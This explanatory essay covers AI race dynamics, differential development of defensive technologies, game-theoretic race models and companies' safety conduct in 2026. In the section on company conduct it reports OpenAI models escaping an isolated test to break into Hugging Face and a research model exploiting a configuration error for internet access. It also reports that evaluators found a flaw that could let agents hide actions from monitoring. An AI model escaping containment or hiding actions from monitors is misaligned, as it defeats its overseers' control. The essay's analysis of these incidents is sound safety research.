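# Race dynamics and the development of defensive technologies before advanced AI

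## What would it mean for protection to be ready before advanced AI?

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed human experts at most intellectual work, including AI research. Researchers worry about two broad dangers. One is misuse, such as a small group using a model to engineer a pathogen or break into a power grid. The other is loss of control, where a system pursues goals its developers never intended and they cannot correct it. A protective technology, which many writers call a "defensive technology", makes such a disaster less likely or less harmful.

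Protection takes time to build. A vaccine needs trials and factories, an old control system in a waterworks needs an engineer to replace it, and nobody can predict how long research on controlling AI systems will take. Meanwhile, companies and states compete over the frontier, which is the capability of the most advanced AI systems at a given time. This competition may or may not be a race, meaning a contest in which arriving first brings a large extra reward, so each side gains by going faster than the other. If it is a race, the dangers will probably arrive sooner, and it is unclear whether protection will speed up too.

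### Two kinds of protection

Some protective work, known as AI safety, aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Other protective work leaves the systems as they are and shields society through measures such as vaccine platforms that engineers can quickly adapt to a new pathogen, air cleaning in buildings, early detection of outbreaks, and hardened software. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this second kind adaptation, and defines it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. The paper urges more adaptation because controlling which systems exist and who has them gets harder as the number of developers grows.

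The two kinds of protection cover different gaps. A hospital network with no known security holes is equally useful against every company's model, while safety work on one model does nothing about the next company's. Michael Nielsen (2024) raises this limit of safety work in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* as an objection to the usual way of stating the AI safety problem. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner favours shielding society against terrorists and hackers. She mentions universal flu vaccines, stockpiled protective equipment and training for infrastructure providers, as a sketch and not as expert advice. She is much less hopeful about adapting to machines more capable than people. Societies have practice in dealing with the misuse of new tools, but none in dealing with such machines.

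The kinds of protection may also differ in how much AI can speed them up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives a reason to expect safety research to lag when AI systems start to do research: safety is harder to measure than capability, so progress on it is harder to automate. Shielding society has a separate bottleneck, because institutions may not move faster when AI does. Some of the shielding work also helps attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard example of software that finds vulnerabilities, which attackers and defenders can both use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for cyber tools that favour defenders and for faster patching, since finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until it is patched.

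### Differential technology development

Differential technology development is the policy of steering the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangers they answer. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom thought that nobody could fully enforce a ban on a commercially attractive technology, at least where it needs no rare materials or large plants, and that with some technologies a single breach could be terminal. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies develop, and possibly in what order. So he proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". For biotechnology, he listed vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics.

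One entry looks odd today. Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth hurrying, because it would shorten the "period of vulnerability" between dangerous self-replicating nanomachines and the defences against them. Nielsen suspects that few people would now class it that way, and wonders whether the label "protective" simply follows whatever people fear most at the time. (He also finds it at least plausible that protection will turn out to need superintelligence, which he calls unsettling.)

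Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) recast it as a principle for research funders and regulators. Their model case is climate policy, where governments advanced low-emission technology ahead of the harm. They distinguish three types of risk-reducing technology in *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, a post asking Effective Altruism Forum readers for feedback. Anders Sandberg, one of the five authors, gives examples in a later chapter, also titled *Differential Technology Development*.

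| Type | How it lowers the risk | Example from Sandberg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety technology | Modifies the risky technology | Carbon capture at fossil-fuel power plants |
| Defensive technology | Leaves the risky technology as it is and reduces the harm | Seat belts and airbags |
| Substitute technology | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Clean energy in place of fossil fuels |

AI safety work belongs in the first row, and vaccines and hardened software belong in the second. The boundaries between rows are not sharp, since a seat belt is arguably a modification of the car. "Defensive" also has a narrower meaning in this table than in most of the debate, where it covers all three rows.

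Sandbrink and colleagues stress that this approach is useful only if someone can tell in advance which technologies reduce risk and someone can change the timing. They find that both conditions sometimes hold. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps this claim but drops the old name for the approach. The historical examples that Sandberg collects roughly support it. Cryptographers are replacing today's encryption before quantum computers can break it, which is a clear success of foresight. In the 1960s, though, Soviet military censors judged a physicist's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar to have no military value and let him publish it. American engineers later used it for the stealth bomber.

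Nielsen questions the first condition. A missile shield could help a country attack, because the country could strike first and survive the reply. This creates a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less secure, so the rival responds. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who immunises his own side first, although Nielsen thinks vaccines are protective on balance. He accepts the category of protective technology for existing technologies such as flame-retardant building materials, but doubts that it works for the long-run effects of new ones, which is where people most want to use it. The same doubt applies to Vitalik Buterin's programme of "defensive acceleration" and to estimates of the offence-defence balance, which is how much it costs to attack compared with how much it costs to protect against the attack.

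### A timing example

Suppose a frontier model gains a dangerous capability at month 0, such as finding and exploiting flaws in the software that runs water plants. Its developer keeps the model on its own servers, behind safeguards. At month 6, cheap models with the same capability appear, some with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and nobody can recall them. The first warning comes at month 0, and repairing the water plants takes 10 months from then. Protection is therefore ready at month 10, after society has been exposed for 4 months.

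In symbols, let *D* be the month in which the danger appears, *L* the lag until cheap copies, *S* the month in which protective work starts and *B* the time it takes to build. Then

exposure = (*S* + *B*) − (*D* + *L*), or zero if that is negative.

With the numbers above, this gives (0 + 10) − (0 + 6) = 4 months. The risk over those 4 months depends on the hazard, the rate at which a disaster would occur given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard of 2% per month, the chance of a disaster before the repairs are done is about 8%.

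| Case | Danger appears | Work starts | Protection ready | Cheap copies | Months exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Start 4 months earlier | 0 | −4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Build in 6 months | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Delay the copies by 4 months | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Slow the frontier by 6 months, work waits for the danger | 6 | 6 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Slow the frontier by 6 months, work starts anyway | 6 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 0 |

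Starting 2 months early, cutting building time by 1 month and delaying the copies by 1 month would together close the same gap. Toner calls the window before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and says it can be lengthened by delaying the copies or by forecasting the capability earlier. She does not expect delay to work for long, because the cost of reproducing a fixed level of capability keeps falling. As an example of forecasting, she cites the trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people with the steps towards a biological weapon. A defender head start is meant to speed up building by giving selected defenders access to a powerful model before it, or an equivalent, is widely available.

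A lag of six months is realistic. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that the lag was six to ten months in tests from January to September 2025. The baseline exposure grows to six months if the lag is four months, and shrinks to three if the lag is seven. These lags compare release dates, so they don't measure how long an attacker needs to get hold of an adequate model or how long it takes to put a working defence in place.

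Pacing, covered in the last two rows of the table, means holding the growth of AI capability to a speed that protection can match. A slowdown gives protection more time only where the work can begin before the danger is seen. If work starts only when someone sees the danger, then *S* equals *D*, and the formula reduces to *B* − *L*, which doesn't depend on the date of the danger. A six-month slowdown then delays both the danger and the protection by six months and leaves the gap as wide as before. Work on air cleaning and vaccine platforms can start early because they work against pathogens nobody has met yet, and old software can be rewritten in safer languages before anyone finds a specific threat. But nobody can start on a patch for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined. In an intermediate case, weaker models show signs of what is coming. If those signs normally appear 2 months ahead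 of the danger, halving the speed of progress makes that 4 months.

All this assumes that the followers slow down too. If the leading developer alone waits until month 3, and the copies still come at month 6, the lag shrinks to 3 months and the exposure grows to 7 months.

The first warning also has to reach defenders. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) uses the term "adaptation lag" for safety and governance measures that trail behind capability. It ties the success of society's measures to the time between a company telling governments about a capability and malicious actors getting it. If a developer delays telling governments by 2 months, a period of exposure that would have lasted 4 months lasts 6.

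For loss of control, *L* is zero because the first system is dangerous even before anyone copies it. Safety work that takes 10 months must start 10 months before the system is ready, or the developer must leave the system unused until the work is done.

The model is crude because it treats exposure as only the absence of the new protection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, about the same comparison of speeds, that existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and that a developer can postpone deployment. Protection that arrives late also still has value. The first version of *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) says the approach can help even after a harmful technology has spread widely.

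### Two games that rivals might be playing

A single willing funder can be enough to start work on defences earlier or build them faster. Sandberg reaches this conclusion by reversing the "unilateralist's curse", the observation that if any one of many actors can take a harmful step alone, somebody eventually will, if only through honest misjudgement. The same reasoning makes it likely that someone will take a beneficial step, such as funding a vaccine programme. But delaying the copies requires every developer able to release one to hold back. Slowing the frontier faces the same problem, as does AI safety work wherever it slows a company down.

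The value of speed depends on whether there is a race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, defines a technological race as a competition in which the largest reward goes to the first company, and concedes that AI may not fit this definition. Companies that enter a market second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think this advantage usually outweighs the advantage of being first. There may also be no finish line, in which case companies would have to keep working to stay ahead. People who describe AI development as a race that one side must win, which is called race framing, skip these questions.

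Suppose that arriving first does pay. Two companies, A and B, each choose between being careful (finishing the safety work before going on) and going fast. In the tables 4 is the best outcome for a company and 1 the worst, with A's number first. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

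A does better by going fast whether B is careful (4 rather than 3) or goes fast (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. It differs from the first table in the order of the two best outcomes:

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
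| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A goes fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A wants to be careful if B is careful, and fast if B is fast, so its best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Suppose A believes that B will be careful with probability *p*, and treat the payoffs as amounts rather than just ranks. Being careful is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A, and going fast is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Being careful is worth more when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation makes going fast worth exactly 1 point more at every value of *p*.

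The two games therefore need different remedies. In a stag hunt, rivals need reassurance, and verification (checking that the other side is keeping an agreement) may be enough to provide it. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would go fast even if it were certain that B would be careful, so something has to change the payoffs. For instance, a fine of 2 points on going fast would make care the better choice whatever the other side does. Reassurance can still be hard to provide in a stag hunt. If being careful alone is a catastrophe worth −5 instead of 1, A needs to be more than seven-eighths sure that B will be careful before choosing care itself.

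*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. When GPT-5.1 matched 604 AI risks involving several actors to six classic games for the paper, each risk fitted three games on average. These are a language model's deliberately generous matches, based on short descriptions, so they cannot show what any company's payoffs are. They are still a reason not to assume that AI rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma just because that game is the best known.

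Which game the companies are playing depends on whether each would rather win alone with a rushed system or arrive together with a safe one. Someone who thinks a rushed system would probably ruin its own builder will model the race as a stag hunt, and someone who thinks the risk is small and the prize enormous will model it as a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals may disagree about this, and one company with prisoner's dilemma preferences is enough to make both go fast. If A has those preferences (the first table) and B has stag hunt preferences (the second table), A goes fast whatever B does, and B, knowing this, goes fast as well.

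In late 2026, the companies competing to build the most advanced AI are mostly American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi compete with them, largely through open-weight models. The United States and China are also rivals as states, and the size of the American lead is disputed. A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next.

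## Why do rivals who fear the same disaster still cut safety?

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt take the players' payoffs as given, so they can't explain why a company would risk a disaster that it fears as much as its rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small model to derive this behaviour from what the competitors want. The paper appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016, and researchers have since borrowed from it or disputed it in several models of AI races.

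### How a lead pays for safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

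In the model, every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. With an enmity of 1, it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. No team wants a disaster or misjudges its probability.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which gives the second team *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays when

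*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore picks the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the second team to overtake:

*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. The second team then gets 0.2 whether it overtakes (0.4 − 0.2) or stays behind (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to overtake. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

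The second team never wins in this example. It makes the leader cut safety just by being close behind.

### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also modeled teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for *μ* = 2 and an enmity of 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
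| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the top row, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. The cut does damage only if the team wins, which has probability 1/*n* with *n* teams. The expected gain and damage balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*). With five teams, each expects to win only one time in five, so its own cut rarely does damage, and safety falls from 1 to 0.4.

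When everyone's capability is public, extra teams also do harm by shrinking the average gap between first and second place, which is *μ*/(*n* + 1). The leader can give up no more than its lead for safety without falling behind.

Extra teams make the race safer in one exceptional case, when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to about 0.5%.

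The harm from knowledge is the odder result. A team that knows nothing settles on one middling level of safety, while a leader that sees a rival right behind it drops nearly all its precautions. A leader that sees a wide gap can relax, but in the table this doesn't make up for the close races. (When both enmity and *μ* are low, making everyone's capability public can be safer than each team knowing only its own.)

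Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, trace much of this to the original model's extreme assumption that the slightest advantage in score wins for certain. They add luck to a race between two competitors, so that small leads no longer decide the outcome. They find that publishing everyone's capability is then often safer than keeping it private, because competitors who learn they are far apart race less hard. The race becomes more dangerous when the loser's system can also do damage, because losers tend to be the ones who cut safety and each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

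Companies publish test scores for their models, so the real situation is probably closest to the bottom row of the table. It is much less clear how much a small lead determines the outcome.

### The prize and the shared danger

Armstrong's model doesn't include time, and each team makes only one choice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing over a "takeoff period", which starts with a model that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. It spends another 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

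More capable models are more dangerous, and so are faster jumps between them. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model. Delay gives that knowledge time to build up, but it also means living with dangerous models for longer. Gan uses "the value of a month" for the net fall in total hazard from one more month of delay. A company keeps delaying as long as the value of a month is above some hurdle, and Gan's model is mostly about what sets that hurdle.

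If one rule set the same research share for all three companies, to maximise their joint profit, the hurdle would be just the cost of waiting for the money. Gan assumes 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. Two forces raise the hurdle when the companies choose separately:

- The hazard externality. A disaster at any company wipes out the stakes of all three, but a company that speeds up counts only the loss of its own stake. This triples the hurdle to 0.75%.
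- The contest. A head start improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, which Gan assumes is half of the industry's final value. A lead of one year multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

With *N* companies, a monthly discount rate *r*, a prize share *π* and a contest strength *κ*, the hurdle for a racing company is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3% a month.

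A racing company therefore refuses a month's delay unless it cuts total hazard by 33 times as much as the common rule would require.

| Case | Share spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
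| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months come from putting 3.1% into Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

The contest explains more of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule than the hazard externality does, averaging 65% over the two orders in which they can be removed. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 of the gap's 69 percentage points, or 91%. Removing the hazard externality first leaves the contest accounting for only 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A company that counts a third of the danger gives three times the relative weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

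The common rule is close to a halt, at 0.06% of computing power. Advanced AI still arrives in 69 months because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do, which multiplies it by about 2,900. If a slowdown also discouraged investment in chips, the same rule would take longer. A rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months is much less effective, leaving the risk at 47%. All these rules serve the companies' joint profits and ignore what everyone else would lose in a disaster and what customers would gain from better models.

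Extra safety work reduces risk much less in a race than under a common rule. If every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing companies would raise their capability research to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, it would be 4.1%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, will not slow the race.

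### How far to trust these numbers

The 18 months, the 75% and the figure that sets how fast safety research reduces the risk are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents them as a scenario rather than an estimate. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend 50% on capability research, then chose the contest strength that produces that figure. The model therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize must be if companies race that fast towards a danger that large, but it can't show that they do.

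If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the race adds 21 percentage points of risk rather than 69. Removing the contest closes 69% of this gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality is the larger cause.

If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no contest strength fits, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push companies past the 50% share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so their estimates should be lower than the full-speed risk the model requires. Still, if a company's leaders believe the risk at full speed is 10%, the model can explain why they hurry without any prize.

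The companies in Gan's model also choose a research share once and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and a high enough risk rules out racing forever.

### When more companies share the same resources

The number of companies matters a lot in Gan's model. Two companies race at 11% with a 53% risk, and four race at the maximum of 95% with an 81% risk. But each new company brings its own computing power, so the industry also grows.

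*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is close to what "advanced AI" means here. Each firm splits its resources between speed and safety. When more firms divide the same total resources, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it does.

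They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a disaster hits a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose the first firm to reach AGI has a 40% chance of a prize worth 50 and a 60% chance of a disaster worth −100 to every firm. Reaching AGI first is then worth 20 − 60 = −40, while staying out when another firm reaches it is worth −60. Every firm therefore races, although each would prefer that nobody built AGI, which is worth 0.

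Extra resources always speed up the arrival of advanced AI, but their effect on risk depends on the same critical number of firms. They can lower the risk when there are few firms, because firms spend part of them on safety, but they raise it above the critical number. Restricting computing power could therefore raise the risk in a small market.

This model also helps explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation but keep building. A rule that binds everyone relieves each company of the pressure to match its rivals, so a company can want the rule for selfish reasons. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a single company can also do some good by convincingly committing to slow down, because its rivals should then slow down too.

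### An experiment with people

All of these models assume that competitors calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put real people in a very simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them as two companies competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points in each round, 2.4 rather than 1 against a safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them.

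A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum for the winner's group (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen it in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions: that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, and that people's taste for risk, measured by a choice between coin-flip gambles, would predict unsafe play. Instead, participants chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both levels, and their taste for risk made no measurable difference. After seeing the early data, the researchers added the 10% group, which played unsafely 64% of the time. That difference is statistically significant in a direct comparison,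 but not in the regressions that control for nationality and other traits. Controlling for nationality matters because 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, against 23% of the 60% group.

The main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Fernández Domingos and Han chose these exploratory regressions after the predictions had failed, so they deserve less trust than a planned test. The clearest pattern is that participants copied their rivals' unsafe choices. In the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. In the regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the effect is less than half as large as in the comparable exploratory regressions and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057).

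The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to play unsafe only when both players had chosen safety in the previous round, and this association was significant in only one version of the regression (p = 0.048). After a player's own unsafe move, the effect of position roughly disappears or reverses. I would bet on copying over the fear of falling behind, but a report requires stronger evidence than a bet.

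The game's design may explain some of the recklessness. As in Armstrong's model, even a tiny lead wins the whole prize. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round game, that move carries a setback risk of only 10% when the maximum risk is 90%, and about 7% when the maximum is 60%. But people played unsafely far more often than this strategy requires, so the design can't fully explain their behavior.

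The experiment also leaves out the shared disaster. A setback hurts only the player who took the risk, so players should be more careful than companies whose risks endanger everyone. And every participant had a rival, so the data can't show how much more safely people would have played without one.

### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 seems at first to directly confirm the models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in 2023 the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's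 *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

The new policy also argues, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. Armstrong's model supports this only in part. If the leader, with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, insists on a safety level of 0.9, the second team can win with a safety level just below 0.7. The leader loses, but the risk of disaster falls from 80% to about 30%. Anthropic's argument holds if a third team is close behind the second. With a gap of 0.1 between those two, the new front-runner has to cut its safety level to 0.1 to stay ahead, and the risk rises to 90%. In Gan's model, one company's restraint lowers the risk, but only by about a quarter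 as much as a common rule does. Neither model covers Anthropic's further point that a company that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research.

The episode is also a poor test of whether one company's commitment slows its rivals, because that would require rivals to believe the commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might do so if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments. Rivals who read the warning had little reason to slow down.

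OpenAI's conduct fits the race models less well, because it held back several times while competitors kept going. In July 2026, its AI models escaped from an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, the company paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It estimated that the extra monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report.

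In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. The repairs may not be complete. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research describe further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

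These pauses don't refute the models, partly because the companies sacrificed little by pausing. With Gan's contest strength, a delay of 11 days lowers a company's odds against each rival by less than 3%. The danger was also unusually easy to trace to one company, because OpenAI's own models broke into a named platform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The break-in had none of these features, and it resembles the private setback in the experiment more than the shared hazard in Gan's model.

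A company would lose more money by cancelling a release than by pausing briefly, but cancelling can make commercial sense as well as improve safety. If a developer's tests show that a new AI model ignores the limits its users set, the developer has a commercial reason to hold it back, because few businesses want such an agent. Armstrong's and Gan's models leave out this incentive because the teams and companies in them have no customers who can refuse a product. The incentive is weaker for dangers that a paying customer would never notice, such as an AI model's ability to help someone else make a pathogen, and it is absent for AI models that a company uses only for its own research.

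## What does calling AI development a race change?

The teams in Armstrong's model know how much they would lose if a rival won, and in one version they can also see how close that rival is. Governments have to guess these things. An official who calls AI development a race is usually guessing that the other side is going as fast as it can and that coming second would be ruinous. Either guess, even if wrong, can make a careful country speed up.

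### How a false belief can come true

Suppose the United States and China are in the same stag hunt as companies A and B, where 4 is the best outcome for each side and 1 the worst. Each then does best by being careful if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be careful too.

| American estimate that China will be careful | Chinese estimate that the US will be careful | First choices | After each sees the other's choice |
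| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70% | Both are careful | Both stay careful (4, 4) |
| 40% | 70% | The US goes fast, China is careful | China speeds up (2, 2) |
| 40% | 40% | Both go fast | Both stay fast (2, 2) |

In the second row, the Americans wrongly expect China to go fast, when it was going to be careful. But once the United States goes fast, China gets 1 by staying careful and 2 by speeding up. It therefore speeds up, which the Americans can take as evidence that they were right.

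Calling AI development a race can speed it up even if the speaker doesn't believe it is one. When an American senator talks up the Chinese threat to win a vote at home, officials in Beijing hear it too. If they conclude that the United States is about to speed up, they have a reason to do the same.

A country's guess about how bad it would be to come second changes its payoffs. If being careful while the other side goes fast would be a catastrophe, the confidence each side needs that the other will be careful can rise to seven-eighths. The two countries in the first row are only 70% confident, so both would go fast.

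Talk of a race can't be self-fulfilling in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side goes fast whatever it expects the other to do. People who warn that such talk is self-fulfilling are therefore making the hopeful assumption that both governments would rather be careful together than win alone.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. The risks included cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the narrative partly reflected real changes, since research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced ambitious goals. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

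Legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, call the race metaphor a possible "hyperstition", a belief that comes true through the actions it inspires. They describe the result as a self-sustaining security dilemma, because each new round of investment seems to confirm the threat. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar snowball effect between American technology controls and China's responses. This is some evidence of a spiral, but weak evidence that calling AI development a race contributes to it, because China had reason to react to export controls however Americans described them.

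### Who used the race with China, and for what

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors later traced how American technology companies used the race with China in their appeals to Washington. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of the co-authors for Transformer, presents much of this work. Its evidence is mostly public requests by companies and their allies, made in newspaper ads, essays, testimony to Congress and the report of a federal commission. It also cites contract values, press reports and comments from a policy expert.

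Companies used the argument for three main purposes:

- Lighter regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors.
- Military spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.
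- Export controls. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called in 2021 for tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for tighter controls.

The AI industry has also invoked international rivalry when addressing the US government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines AI companies' submissions to the White House on its AI Action Plan, including OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds that industry witnesses often appealed to rivalry between countries in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024.

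These documents firmly establish that companies made the argument, but not that it got them what they wanted, since a firm can warn about China and win a contract for other reasons. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their position when he mentions China, as Responsible Statecraft reports. But Andreessen has an interest in this argument and is describing his own persuasiveness. In the same article, Shakeel Hashim, one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, infers from lobbyists' continued use of the argument that they see it working. It doesn't always work. Arbel and Tokson quote ads for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that warned against letting China "get the upper hand", but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop the moratorium.

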